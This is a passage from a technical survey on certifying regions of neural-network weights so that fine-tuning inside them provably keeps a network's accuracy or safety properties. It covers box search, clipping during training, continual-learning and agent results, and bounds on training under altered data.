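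Larger models seem to have wider basins. Qwen2.5-32B's basin is nearly twice as wide as the 7B model's, while the 0.5B model hardly has one. Doubling σ doubles the certified distance if p stays the same. Chen and colleagues expect that as models grow, the certified distance will increase while the distance needed to learn a new task shrinks, until the two overlap. They say current models have not fully reached that point.

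### Average-case and worst-case flatness

A network is flat on average if random noise on its weights barely raises its loss, and flat in the worst case if no weight change within a given distance raises it much. A network can be flat on average without being flat in the worst case. Smoothing turns flatness on average into a worst-case guarantee, but only for the average over noisy copies of the network and for weight changes of size around σ, the standard deviation of the noise.

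Chen and colleagues compared training methods aimed at each kind of flatness. They trained language models with 127 million weights on web text for 40,000 steps. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) computes gradients at an estimate of the worst nearby weights, while their own method computes them at randomly perturbed weights. They then measured the loss on the original text after adding noise, and again after fine-tuning on C4, another collection of web text:

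| Change to the weights | Approximate length | Ordinary training | SAM, radius 1 | Random noise, σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.05 | 3.08 | 3.11 |
| Noise of scale 0.01 | 113 | 3.13 | 3.12 | 3.13 |
| Noise of scale 0.035 | 394 | 7.41 | 5.01 | 3.52 |
| Fine-tuning on C4 | 1.1 | 4.90 | 3.26 | 3.37 |
| Further fine-tuning on C4 | 3.9 | 8.53 | 8.26 | 6.69 |

Training with random noise protected the model best against large changes of both kinds. SAM takes about twice as much computation per step, but it did slightly better after the shorter fine-tuning run, so the results don't show that average-case flatness is always the better target.

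They also count against the conjecture that fine-tuning is no worse than noise. With ordinary training, fine-tuning that moved the weights by about 1.1 raised the loss far more than noise of length 113 did. C4 is ordinary web text, so the damage didn't require harmful data. These are measurements of particular runs, and the smoothing formula can't turn them into certificates because it needs a score between 0 and 1, while the loss has no upper limit.

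## Finding the largest region a proof can cover

The bounds in the earlier sections test a region that someone has already chosen. To find a good one, a developer needs a search that enlarges the region as far as the proof allows. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues write this as an optimization problem:

maximize the size of T, subject to: every network in T has an average error of at most δ

T is a connected region that contains the trained weights θ, the error is one minus accuracy, and δ is the largest error the developer will accept. The size of T could mean its volume, but no specific measure is given.

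### Why an easier problem still gives a valid answer

Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a real network. T may have any shape, and the set of safe weights is usually too irregular to describe. Even for a given T, finding its worst network is a hard verification problem. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore restrict T to boxes and replace the true worst-case error with the upper limit that IBP computes:

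maximize size(l, u), subject to: E(l, u) ≤ δ

Here l and u hold the lower and upper limits of every weight, and E is IBP's worst-case error, averaged over the data.

Any box that satisfies the new constraint also satisfies the old one, because the true worst-case error is never higher than E. Suppose δ is 15%. A box with E = 14% is valid however loose the IBP bound is. A box with E = 18% and a true worst case of 11% is also valid, but the search rejects it. Loose bounds therefore make the region smaller without making the certificate false. The same is true if the search gets stuck at a box that small adjustments can't improve, so in practice the "largest" region is the largest box the search found.

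### The search step by step

The search combines the size and the constraint in one formula, called a Lagrangian:

L = size(l, u) + λ(δ − E(l, u))

The nonnegative number λ sets how heavily L penalizes error. The search changes the limits to raise L and changes λ to lower it. When E is above δ, the term in parentheses is negative, so lowering L means raising λ, which puts more weight on reducing the error in the next step. When E is below δ, λ falls and the box grows more freely.

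1. Start with a box that contains θ.
2. Take a batch of examples (400 in the image experiments), run IBP on it and compute E with soft accuracy.
3. Update λ by subtracting a small multiple of δ − E, and set it to zero if it becomes negative.
4. Move every lower and upper limit a small step in the direction that raises L. If a limit has crossed the original weight, move it back so that θ stays in the box.
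5. Repeat, saving the current box at regular intervals. On MNIST the search runs for 200 steps and saves a box every 20.
6. Compute the worst-case true accuracy of each saved box. This last number is the certificate.

The published formulas for steps 3 and 4 have the opposite signs. With the Lagrangian as stated, they would shrink the box and raise λ when the constraint holds with slack. They are correct for the same problem written as a minimization, so an implementation should use either the maximization or the minimization form throughout.

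The search takes a modest time on small networks. For two tasks made from MNIST digits, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report an average total of 43 seconds, including 13 for the search. Training on the same tasks without protection took 16 seconds.

### Two steps by hand

Take the neuron with weights (2, −1) again, but with the input (1, 0.5). Its output is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the specification is that the output must not be negative. If the weights have half-widths r₁ and r₂, the lowest output is 1.5 − r₁ − 0.5r₂, which takes the place of δ − E. For the size we use ln r₁ + ln r₂, which increases with the area of the box. The Lagrangian is:

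L = ln r₁ + ln r₂ + λ(1.5 − r₁ − 0.5r₂)

Its slope is 1/r₁ − λ with respect to the first half-width and 1/r₂ − 0.5λ with respect to the second. We start with r₁ = r₂ = 1 and λ = 1, and use a step size of 1 for λ and 0.2 for the half-widths.

In the first step, the lowest output is 1.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 0, so the constraint is exactly met and λ stays at 1. The slopes are 0 and 0.5, so r₁ stays at 1 and r₂ grows to 1.1.

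In the second step, the lowest output is −0.05, so λ rises to 1.05. The first slope is now 1 − 1.05 = −0.05, so r₁ shrinks to 0.99. The second slope is 0.91 − 0.53 = 0.38, so r₂ grows to about 1.18.

The lowest output is now about −0.08, so a search that stopped here would return a box containing networks that fail. This is why the final certificate needs a separate calculation. Reducing both half-widths by 5% would make this box valid. If the search continues, it settles at r₁ = 0.75 and r₂ = 1.5, where the lowest output is zero and the area is 4.5, up from 4 at the start.

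### Why the largest box is not the most useful one

The second weight's interval is twice as wide as the first's because its input is half as large. If that input were 0.01, the best half-widths would be about 1 and 100, and nearly all of the area would come from a weight that hardly affects the output.

Suppose the next task needs the first weight to fall from 2 to 1. The largest box doesn't allow this, because its lower limit for that weight is 1.25. A box with half-widths of 1.2 and 0.6 does allow it, although its area is smaller, at 2.88. A larger region is certain to be at least as good for the new task only if it contains the smaller one, and neither of these boxes contains the other.

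Other measures of size have their own problems. Maximizing r₁ + r₂ would give r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 3, which freezes the first weight. Volume drops to zero when a single weight can't move, even if the others can. For that reason, *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* uses the sum of the half-widths to report how much room remains.

Boxes with separate lower and upper limits can also grow forever. Raising either weight of the neuron only raises its output, so a search could keep raising both upper limits. Something similar can happen in a larger network when a ReLU unit outputs zero for every example, because lowering its bias further changes nothing.

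This may partly explain what Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues saw when they ran a search for 1,000 steps. The box was still growing at the end, but the boxes that gave the best accuracy on the second task had appeared early. They attribute this to the search widening the ranges of weights that contribute little to the output while almost freezing the weights the next task needs.

### Steering the search

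The simplest remedy is to stop early and keep several of the saved boxes. When the developer trains on the next task, the program can project the weights onto the nearest saved box, or onto the one that gives the lowest loss on the current batch. In the example, the starting box (half-widths 1 and 1) lets the first weight fall by 0.9, and the final box (0.75 and 1.5) lets the second fall by 1.3. An update may use either box, but it can't make both changes, because together they would give an output of −0.05.

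Another remedy is to freeze the weights that matter most to the old task, which leaves more of the error allowance for the rest. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues measured importance in two ways. Fisher information measures how strongly the network's predicted probabilities react to a small change in a weight, and synaptic intelligence measures how much each weight contributed to reducing the loss during training. They also describe a softer version that subtracts a penalty from the region's size when important weights have a lot of room to change.

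The most effective remedy uses a small sample of data from the next task, called a lookahead buffer. The program works out which weights matter for the new task, lets those vary and freezes the rest. The sample affects only which box the search finds, and the certificate covers every network in that box. A misleading sample would therefore make the box less useful without weakening the guarantee.

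They compared these options on MNIST digits with a small convolutional network. The network first learned two digits, then two more, and had to choose among all the digits without being told which task an image came from. The table shows average accuracy on the second task over 15 runs, with standard deviations.

| Method | Share of weights frozen | Synaptic intelligence | Fisher information |
|---|---|---|---|
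| No freezing | 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Freezing based on the old task | 5% | 0.39 ± 0.24 | 0.39 ± 0.25 |
| Freezing based on the old task | 50% | 0.14 ± 0.11 | 0.14 ± 0.10 |
| Freezing based on a sample of the next task | 50% | 0.37 ± 0.22 | 0.35 ± 0.18 |
| Freezing based on a sample of the next task | 82.5% | 0.73 ± 0.18 | 0.73 ± 0.15 |
| Freezing based on a sample of the next task | 95% | 0.07 ± 0.14 | 0.05 ± 0.12 |

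Scores vary widely between runs, with a mean of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.24, so one run could easily score 0.2 and another 0.6. Averaging 15 runs reduces the uncertainty to about 0.06, so the gain from using the sample (0.39 to 0.73) is well outside the noise. The best share to freeze without a sample is much less certain, since freezing 5%, 10% or 15% gave nearly the same results.

The figure of 0.73 is also somewhat optimistic, because it comes from the best of seven settings, judged by accuracy on the second task itself. Freezing 95% instead of 82.5% would have given a worse result than no freezing. In the language-model experiments, freezing made little difference unless the search used a sample of the next task.

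### Preparing the network before the search

Training can also make a region more useful before the search begins. After learning its first digits, a network tends to confidently classify every new image as one of them. Its weights must then move far before it can give any other answer, and the box may not extend that far.

In their image experiments, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues reduce this confidence by adding a term to the training loss that penalizes the network for favoring any class on random noise. They draw each noise input uniformly between the lowest and highest values in the data. The noise must not resemble the real data, or the penalty would interfere with the first task. The penalty is meant to put θ closer to useful solutions and does not directly widen the box.

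### Starting too large and shrinking

InterContiNet, the method in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, instead starts with a box that is too large and shrinks it until the proof succeeds. It trains on each task in two phases. The first uses ordinary training to move the center of the box, keeping the center inside the previous task's box. The second fixes the center, starts the half-widths as large as the previous box allows, and then shrinks them with gradient steps to reduce the worst-case loss.

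The second phase would shrink every half-width to zero if it continued, so it stops once IBP's worst-case accuracy exceeds a chosen fraction of the ordinary accuracy. For example, if the fraction is 95%, a network with 95.3% ordinary accuracy gets a guaranteed accuracy of about 90.5%.

The boxes are symmetric around their centers, which wastes room. Suppose the first task allows a weight to range from 1.6 to 2.4, and the second task moves its center to 2.3. The new interval can extend only 0.1 in each direction, from 2.2 to 2.4. Later tasks can't use the values between 1.6 and 2.2, even if those values were harmless. Setting the lower and upper limits separately avoids this.

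Wołczyk and colleagues tested the method on sequences of five tasks with two classes each. The table compares its average accuracy with that of Learning without Forgetting, which trains the network to keep reproducing its old outputs and gives no guarantee.

| Data and setting | InterContiNet | Learning without Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, task known | 98.9% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, all ten digits, task unknown | 40.7% | 49.4% |
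| CIFAR-10, task known | 72.6% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-10, all ten classes, task unknown | 19.1% | 13.9% |

The guarantees on photographs were very weak. For CIFAR-10, the stopping rule required a worst-case accuracy of only 10% of the ordinary accuracy, although guessing gets half the answers right in a two-class task. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it required only 5%. Wołczyk and colleagues found that the network could still learn its twentieth CIFAR-100 task, which they take as evidence that the region doesn't collapse quickly. Because the rule was so lenient, we can infer little from this about how much room a useful guarantee would leave.

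They also point out two limits of the guarantee. It covers only the training examples, so accuracy could be lower on new data. It also excludes batch normalization, a common component that rescales each unit's values using running statistics, because nobody can predict how those statistics will change. Freezing the statistics after the first task might solve this, but they had not tried it.

Besides the numerical instability described earlier, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, who developed a competing search method, criticize the shrinking procedure because it can collapse. In their tests, its intervals became so narrow that it adapted poorly to new tasks, and computing them took 52 seconds, compared with 13 for their own method.

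### Searching in a smaller space

The instability comes partly from having to control an interval for every weight. *HINT* (Krukowski, Bielawska et al., 2024) reduces the number of intervals by using a hypernetwork, a network whose outputs are the weights of another network. Each task has an embedding, a short list of numbers that tells the hypernetwork which weights to produce. *HINT* puts an interval around each of these numbers and uses IBP to turn the intervals into a box of weights. It then uses IBP again to bound the outputs of the network that uses those weights. Training combines the ordinary loss with the worst-case loss, so it favors boxes in which all the weights perform well.

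For one set of weights to handle every task, the embedding intervals must overlap. The method keeps each center within a fixed distance of zero and extends the interval by that distance on both sides, so every interval contains zero. After the last task, the developer can take the center of the overlap, generate one network from it and discard the hypernetwork.

When the network is given the task's identity, HINT reaches 90.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against InterContiNet's 72.6%, and 79.2% against 42.0% on CIFAR-100. Each task has its own weights in this setting, so there is less to forget. Krukowski and colleagues also added batch normalization to the image network, which may explain some of the gain. With a single set of weights for all tasks, HINT's lead on CIFAR-10 is smaller, at 74.0% against 69.5%, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 is only about 15%.

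Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues object that the guarantee isn't strictly sound. Learning a new task changes the hypernetwork, which can change the weights it produces for old tasks. A penalty discourages such changes but doesn't prevent them. For example, suppose a hypernetwork multiplies an embedding between 0.9 and 1.1 by 2, which gives a weight between 1.8 and 2.2. If later training changes the multiplier to 2.2, the weight lies between 1.98 and 2.42, and values above 2.2 are outside the box that the proof covered.

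Krukowski and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee lasts only while the penalty remains effective. Their theorem doesn't close this gap, because it assumes that every embedding in each old interval still produces correct outputs after the final task, which is what a certificate should prove. A developer could repair the method by storing the certified box of weights for each old task and clamping the final weights to the intersection of those boxes, if it is nonempty.

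### Adding up many boxes

A single box can cover only one part of the safe set. In the network with output ab, for example, both (2, 2) and (−2, −2) are safe, but no safe box contains both. Wicker and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of many safe boxes, which gives the lower bound on a Bayesian network's safety described earlier. Each box is wider in the directions of weights whose distributions are wider, and either IBP or linear bounds can check that it is safe.

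After many draws, they merge the boxes that overlap, because the shared part would otherwise count twice. Replacing two boxes with the smallest box around both can add points that no proof has covered. For example, if one box runs from 0 to 1 in both weights and another from 0.5 to 1.5, the smallest box around both contains the point (0, 1.5), which is in neither.

If the weights are independent, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities that each weight falls between its limits, so large networks are hard to cover. With a million weights, a box that contains 99.99% of each weight's distribution has a probability of only about 10⁻⁴³. To reach even a third, the box has to extend about five standard deviations from the mean for every weight. Wider boxes increase the sum only if they still pass the test.

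Wicker and colleagues tried the method on a network that advises pilots how to avoid collisions and has one hidden layer of 512 units. For a property requiring it to advise a descent in certain situations, IBP gave a lower bound of 0.974 after 10,500 draws and 136 seconds. Linear bounds gave 0.980 but took 723 seconds. For an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 256 units, more than half of 100 test images had a guaranteed probability above 0.9.

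Their later study, *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, also covers the averaged prediction of all the networks in the distribution. It divides the weight space into boxes, bounds the output in each one and averages these bounds, weighted by the boxes' probabilities. Not every box has to be safe, because the average may still be safe when a few networks are unsafe.

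Random boxes can miss much of the safe set. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) argues that they give bounds that underestimate a network's robustness, and it instead enlarges the region over repeated rounds. On MNIST networks, the bound became meaningful after 8 rounds and reached its highest value by round 13.

*Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) uses safe boxes in a different way that is closer to fine-tuning. It studies networks that control a system over an unlimited time. Its method searches for a box around the average weights in which every network keeps the system safe, and the controller then rejects any randomly drawn weights that fall outside the box. Like projection, this rejection step keeps unproven weights out of use. The paper calls the box a "somewhat restrictive shape" and suggests looking for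 more general ones.

In fine-tuning, the distribution over future weights is unknown, so adding up probabilities doesn't show which boxes are worth having. The boxes are still useful because an update is safe if the final weights lie in any certified box. Training may pass through unproven weights on the way, as long as nobody deploys them.

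## Fine-tuning inside a certified region

Once a search has produced a certified box, a developer can fine-tune the network with any method that leaves the final weights inside it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use projected gradient descent, which is ordinary training with one extra operation after each update:

1. Store the lower and upper limit of every weight along with the network.
2. Compute an ordinary update from a batch of new data, using whatever loss and optimizer suit the task.
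3. Clip the result. A weight below its lower limit returns to that limit, a weight above its upper limit returns to that one, and all other weights keep their new values.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and stop when accuracy on held-out data from the new task no longer improves.
5. Compare every weight of the finished network with its limits.

Step 5 is needed because operations after training, such as converting the weights to a shorter number format, may push a weight over its limit. Averaging several saved copies of the network, a common way to improve accuracy, can't do this if all the copies come from the same box, because the average of numbers between two limits also lies between them.

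Clipping takes two comparisons per weight, far less work than computing a gradient. Even so, the search for the box accounted for only about half of the extra time in the timing test on two MNIST tasks. Choosing among several saved boxes during training may account for part of the rest.

### Clipping at every step or once at the end

The guarantee depends only on the final weights, so a developer could also train without constraints and clip the weights to the certified region once at the end. Both procedures give the same guarantee, but they can produce different networks.

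The neuron with weights (2, −1) must not give a negative output on the input (1, 0.5). The search in the previous section found a box in which the first weight ranges from 1.25 to 2.75 and the second from −2.5 to 0.5. Suppose the new task requires an output of −1.2 on the input (1, 1), where the neuron currently gives 1. The two components of this input are equal, so gradient descent lowers both weights at the same rate.

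| Procedure | Final weights | New task (target −1.2) | Old task (must not be negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | (0.9, −2.1) | −1.2 | −0.15 |
| Clip once at the end | (1.25, −2.1) | −0.85 | 0.2 |
| Clip at every step | (1.25, −2.45) | −1.2 | 0.025 |

Without clipping, the neuron learns the new task but violates the old specification. Clipping only at the end restores the old specification but misses the new target, because no further training compensates for the clipping. With clipping at every step, the first weight stops at 1.25 while the error is still large, and the remaining steps lower the second weight until the neuron reaches the target.

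In a large network, clipping once at the end can move many weights at the same time and produce a combination that training never tried. Clipping at every step also gives every intermediate network the guarantee, which is useful for an agent that acts while it learns. However, it isn't always better, because training can get stuck at the edge of the box, while an unrestricted run might leave the box and come back in at a better point.

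### Staying inside several regions

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues protect a sequence of tasks by computing a new box around the current weights after each task and intersecting it with the earlier boxes.

Suppose the box for the first task allows a weight to range from 0.2 to 0.8. Training on the second task moves the weight to 0.7, and the box for that task allows 0.4 to 1.1. The range that protects both tasks is 0.4 to 0.8. Training on the third task moves the weight to 0.45, and the box for that task allows 0.3 to 0.5. The range that protects all three tasks is 0.4 to 0.5, a sixth of the original range.

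With this procedure the intersection can become very small but not empty, because training keeps the current weights inside all the old boxes and the new box must contain them too. The procedure can still fail if the old boxes leave too little room for the network to reach the required accuracy on the new task. The current weights then don't meet that task's specification, so no valid box can contain them.

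Empty intersections arise when the boxes belong to networks trained separately. If one team's box allows a weight to range from 0.2 to 0.8 and another team's allows 0.9 to 1.3, no value lies in both ranges. One such weight among millions makes the intersection empty, even if some network outside both boxes could do both tasks.

### A new region from stored data

A developer who has kept some old data can move beyond the original box, which covers only part of the safe set, by certifying a new one. Suppose the weight with a range of 0.2 to 0.8 has reached 0.8, and the new task would benefit from a higher value. The developer can run the search again around the current weights, using stored examples from the old task. The new box might allow 0.6 to 1.1. It has its own proof, so the weight can pass 0.8 even though the first certificate no longer applies.

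Whenever the network misses a target accuracy on the current task (65% for Split-MNIST), Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues draw 200 stored examples from each old task, search for a new box and continue training inside it. They allow one to seven of these restarts per task, depending on the experiment.

The stored sample limits the new guarantee. With 200 fresh examples, Hoeffding's inequality deducts 10.7 percentage points from the sample accuracy at 99% confidence. The guarantee also depends on whether each old task has its own threshold. The formal version of the method gives each task one, but the pseudocode passes a single pooled sample to the search. If the constraint applies only to the pooled average, a floor of 80% over four old tasks would allow three of them to score 95% and the fourth 35%.

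Restarting also requires examples of the old task. Certifying in advance avoids this for users who stay inside the box, so the publisher can release the model without sharing its data.

### Results on image classifiers

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues split MNIST into five tasks, each with one odd and one even digit, and did something similar with the classes of CIFAR-10. They tested three versions of the problem, which differ in what the network has to decide:

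| Information about the task | Split-MNIST | Split-CIFAR |
|---|---|---|
| The network knows which pair the image comes from | Which of the two digits is it? | Which of the two classes is it? |
| The question is the same for every pair | Is the digit odd or even? | Is it an animal? |
| The network gets no hint | Which of all the digits so far is it? | Which of all the classes so far is it? |

For Split-MNIST, they used a network with two convolutional layers of eight channels each and one fully connected layer, and certified all of it. They averaged the results over 100 runs, or 15 when the method used stored data. They compared against unprotected training, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), Learning without Forgetting, InterContiNet, and A-GEM, which stores old examples and adjusts any update that would raise the average loss on them.

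When the network knew the pair, all the continual-learning methods learned new digits without losing the old ones. In the other two versions, average accuracy fell as the number of tasks grew. The certified method was competitive with the baselines in both, and it kept more of its accuracy on the first task in the odd-or-even version. In the version without hints, it outperformed A-GEM with 15,000 stored examples.

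The Split-CIFAR experiments started from a ResNet18 pretrained on other images, and after the first task only the classifier on top was certified and updated. The main text describes this classifier as a single linear layer, but the appendix describes a multilayer network, for which the bounds would be looser. In the animal version, the method was consistently more accurate than the baselines, although its guaranteed accuracy was below the accuracy the baselines achieved. In the version without hints, every method did poorly.

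The experiments on both data sets show a gap between certified and observed accuracy, but Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues plot it without listing the numbers. Some gap is inevitable because the certified accuracy has to hold for the worst network in the box, not just the one that training produced. The search also enlarges the box until the certified accuracy is close to the chosen minimum, so a developer who sets a low minimum will get a wide gap and a lot of room to train. A small gap could mean only that the box is tiny.

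### Results on language-model classifiers

The language-model experiments certify even less of the system, only a linear layer. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained this layer on embeddings from commercial and open models, including OpenAI's 3-large and Voyage-3, to detect hate speech in the Jigsaw data set of online comments. They computed a box for the layer that guaranteed a minimum macro accuracy on Jigsaw. They then fine-tuned the layer inside the box for one pass through each of five other hate-speech data sets, including one of tweets and one of messages with emoji.

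A second experiment used the same procedure for sentiment analysis. The classifier first learned to label English texts as negative, neutral or positive, and then learned to do the same in other languages.

In both experiments, the box guaranteed a useful minimum accuracy on the original task. Accuracy on the new task was sometimes slightly lower than the baseline and sometimes equal or higher. However, the baselines make it difficult to judge how much the restriction lowered accuracy on the new task. They were classifiers trained with EWC, on M2-BERT embeddings for hate speech and Voyage-3 embeddings for sentiment. A classifier with better embeddings could beat them even if restricting it to a box lowered its accuracy considerably. Measuring the effect of the restriction would require training on the same embeddings with and without the box.

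For these classifiers, certified and observed accuracy differ because observed accuracy measures one network, while certified accuracy counts a text as an error if any network in the box misclassifies it. Loose bounds don't contribute to the gap, because interval arithmetic is exact for a linear layer on fixed embeddings. Each class has its own weights, so one network in the box can give the correct class its lowest score and every other class its highest.

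These experiments extend the guarantee to systems built on large models, but not to the large models themselves. The certified part assigns labels and doesn't generate text.

### Results on game-playing agents

Anisimov and colleagues apply the same procedure to agents in small grid worlds and certify every weight of the network that chooses the moves. They fine-tune with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and clip the weights after every gradient step. PPO also trains a second network to estimate future rewards. Its weights are not restricted, because it doesn't choose moves and isn't needed after training.

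In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal without falling into holes, and the holes are in different places in the second task. The input includes the agent's position and an indicator of the current task. In Poisoned Apple, the agent collects safe apples and avoids poisoned ones, with no indicator of the current task. The networks have two hidden layers, with 64 units each for Frozen Lake and 256 each for Poisoned Apple.

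The table shows in how many of the first task's dangerous states the agent still chose a safe move after fine-tuning on the second task, averaged over ten random seeds.

| Environment | Safe, unprotected | Safe, EWC | Safe, SafeAdapt | Second-task success, SafeAdapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, standard 4×4 map | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, diagonal 4×4 map | 0.53 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
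| Frozen Lake, diagonal 6×6 map | 0.52 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, diagonal 8×8 map | 0.49 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Poisoned Apple, 5×5 map | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An agent that acts unsafely in only a few states can still fail most episodes. On the standard 4×4 map, the unprotected agent was safe in 88% of dangerous states but avoided the holes in only 10% of runs, while the EWC agent avoided them in 60%. In Poisoned Apple, every agent completed the first task without touching a poisoned apple, because none of them reached the states where they would have acted unsafely. The certificate also covers those states. Anisimov and colleagues report only one penalty strength for EWC, and a stronger penalty might have preserved more safety.

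On the second task, the unprotected and EWC agents reached the goal every time, including on the 8×8 map. SafeAdapt scored 0.88 on that map, with a standard deviation of 0.33. These numbers fit seven successes in eight runs but not any result from ten runs of one episode each. If there were eight runs, the drop comes from a single failure, and the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 47% to nearly 100%.

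The task indicator may explain why the restriction reduces performance so little in Frozen Lake. If the indicator is 0 in the first task, the network multiplies its weights on that input by zero in every state the proof covers, so the proof puts no limit on those weights. Fine-tuning can then change them to alter the agent's behavior in the second task only. Language models and most image classifiers have no such input.

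The guarantee covers safe moves but not success on the first task. In Poisoned Apple, the agent's reward on the first task fell from 1.96 to 0.91 after fine-tuning, exactly as it did for the unprotected agent. To preserve the reward, a developer would have to include it in the specification, which would restrict the update further.

### Bounding every network that training could reach

The reverse approach leaves training unrestricted and calculates where the weights could end up. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) assume that someone may change a limited amount of the training data. They compute a box containing every weight vector that training could produce under such changes, and test whether the whole box meets the specification.

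An attacker may alter up to n examples in each batch by a limited amount, remove up to n examples, or replace up to n examples with anything. The initial weights, the order of the data, and settings such as the learning rate must stay the same.

The box starts as a single point, the initial weights. One training step then works as follows:

1. For each example in the batch, run interval bound propagation with the current box of weights to get limits on every unit and output.
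2. Run the backward pass with interval arithmetic too, which gives a lower and an upper limit on the gradient of each weight for that example.
3. Combine the examples into limits on the average gradient, allowing for the n examples that may have changed.
4. Subtract the learning rate times the highest average gradient from each weight's lower limit, and the learning rate times the lowest average gradient from its upper limit.

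Suppose a batch has four examples whose gradients for one weight are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, and an attacker may replace one of them. A replacement could have an enormous gradient, so the training procedure must limit every example's gradient, here to between −0.5 and 0.5. The highest possible average comes from replacing −0.1 with 0.5, which gives 1.2/4 = 0.3. The lowest comes from replacing 0.4 with −0.5, which gives −0.3/4 = −0.075. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting weight of 1, the new weight lies between 0.97 and 1.0075. Training on the original data would give 0.985.

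This calculation picks the worst examples to replace separately for each weight, although a real attacker has to choose the same examples for all of them. It also allows n changes in every batch, so it overstates what an attacker with n changes in total could do. Both simplifications are sound, but they make the box wider. Larger batches narrow it, because n examples then have less influence on the average.

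Sosnin and colleagues also used the method for fine-tuning. They trained a small convolutional network to distinguish normal from abnormal retinal scans, leaving out the rarest type of abnormality. They then fine-tuned its last layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them of the missing type. If an attacker could change only labels, the guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original network's until about 600 labels per batch were wrong, or 20% of the new scans. If the attacker could instead alter the images by more than 0.02 per pixel, about 500 altered scans removed the guaranteed benefit of fine-tuning.

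Another test involved fine-tuning the fully connected layers of a network that predicts steering angles from road images. The guaranteed error bound grew with the number of wrong labels and was very sensitive to how wrong each label could be.

On MNIST with some labels flipped, the method computed its guarantees in a few seconds. A competing method that trains 3,000 separate models took about 20 hours but gave stronger guarantees in every test.

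### Why the bounds grow with every step

In step 4, each weight's interval widens by the learning rate times the width of its gradient interval. That width is never negative, so the computed box can't shrink, even when real training would bring different starting points closer together.

For example, suppose a weight w has gradient w − 3 and the learning rate is 0.1. If w lies between 1 and 2, one step turns 1 into 1.2 and 2 into 2.1, so the true interval's width falls from 1 to 0.9. Interval arithmetic puts the gradient between −2 and −1, then combines the lowest weight with the smallest increase and the highest weight with the largest, which gives 1.1 to 2.2. Each step shrinks the true width by 10% but increases the computed width by 10%, so after 14 steps they are 0.23 and 3.8.

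In a neural network, the box's growth accelerates because a wider box produces wider gradient intervals, which widen the box further at the next step. Once the sign of a ReLU unit's input becomes uncertain, the backward pass must also account for both the on and off states of the unit.

Sosnin and colleagues measured the looseness on a model with ten parameters, trained for 14 steps on 128 points, where an attacker could flip one label. The problem was small enough to solve exactly with mixed-integer programming and to check by trying every flip. The table gives the total width of all ten intervals.

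| Method | Total width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
| Linear relaxation of all 14 steps together | 207.7 | 157 seconds |
| Exact solution of each step separately | 198.5 | 290 seconds |
| Exact solution of all 14 steps together | 15.3 | 3,240 seconds |

Interval arithmetic made the total about 22 times too wide. Solving each step exactly didn't help much, because the method still reduces the possible weights to a box between steps, which loses every relationship between the weights. Only the calculation that followed all 14 steps together kept those relationships, and it took nearly an hour for ten parameters.

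Sosnin and colleagues used interval arithmetic for real networks and found that useful guarantees often require large batches or few passes through the data. Guarantees were also weaker for wider and deeper networks, and the bounds loosened faster at higher learning rates.

This approach also can't replace a region certificate for a publisher whose users bring their own data, because it needs the actual training data and procedure and covers only limited changes to that data.

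A developer who controls the fine-tuning could combine the two approaches. If training clips the weights to a certified box after every step, the program can clip its computed limits to the same box, so they never extend beyond it. The certified box would protect the old task, and the clipped limits would show how much a few bad examples could reduce accuracy on the new one.

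## How certified regions compare with real fine-tuning steps

Clipping keeps fine-tuned weights inside a certified box, but it may discard much of the change that training would otherwise have made. To measure this, a developer can fine-tune the same network without the box and compare the displacement (the difference between the weights after fine-tuning and before it) with the box's half-widths. If the displacement fits, the guarantee covers the fine-tuned network without any clipping. If it is a thousand times too large, the developer needs a larger region or a different kind of update.

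### Making the comparison fair

The sizes of the certified region and the fine-tuning step have to be measured on the same network, since rescaling ReLU units changes the weights without changing the network's behavior. The property has to match too, because a box certified for one image can be much wider than a box certified for 10,000.

Certificates for boxes limit the change in each weight, while studies of fine-tuning usually report the Euclidean length of the whole displacement. If that length is L and the network has n weights, the largest single change lies between L/√n and L. The displacement must therefore be outside a uniform box of half-width r if L/√n is above r, and inside it if L is at most r. With a million weights, L/√n and L differ by a factor of 1,000, so the length alone often can't show whether the displacement is inside the box.

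Three measures work when both the displacement and the half-widths are available:

- The share of weights that leave the box.
- The largest ratio of a weight's movement to its half-width.
- The largest fraction of the displacement that stays inside, found by scaling the whole update down until it fits.

If the box extends further on one side than the other, the half-width here means the distance to the limit on the side the weight moved toward. Take an update to four weights:

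| Weight | Displacement | Half-width | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 10 |

A quarter of the weights leave the box, the largest ratio is 10, and only 10% of the displacement fits inside it. For a box, the fraction that fits is 1 divided by the largest ratio when that ratio is above 1. The fraction is still worth computing because it also applies to balls, zonotopes and sets of several boxes, where a ratio for each weight has no clear meaning.

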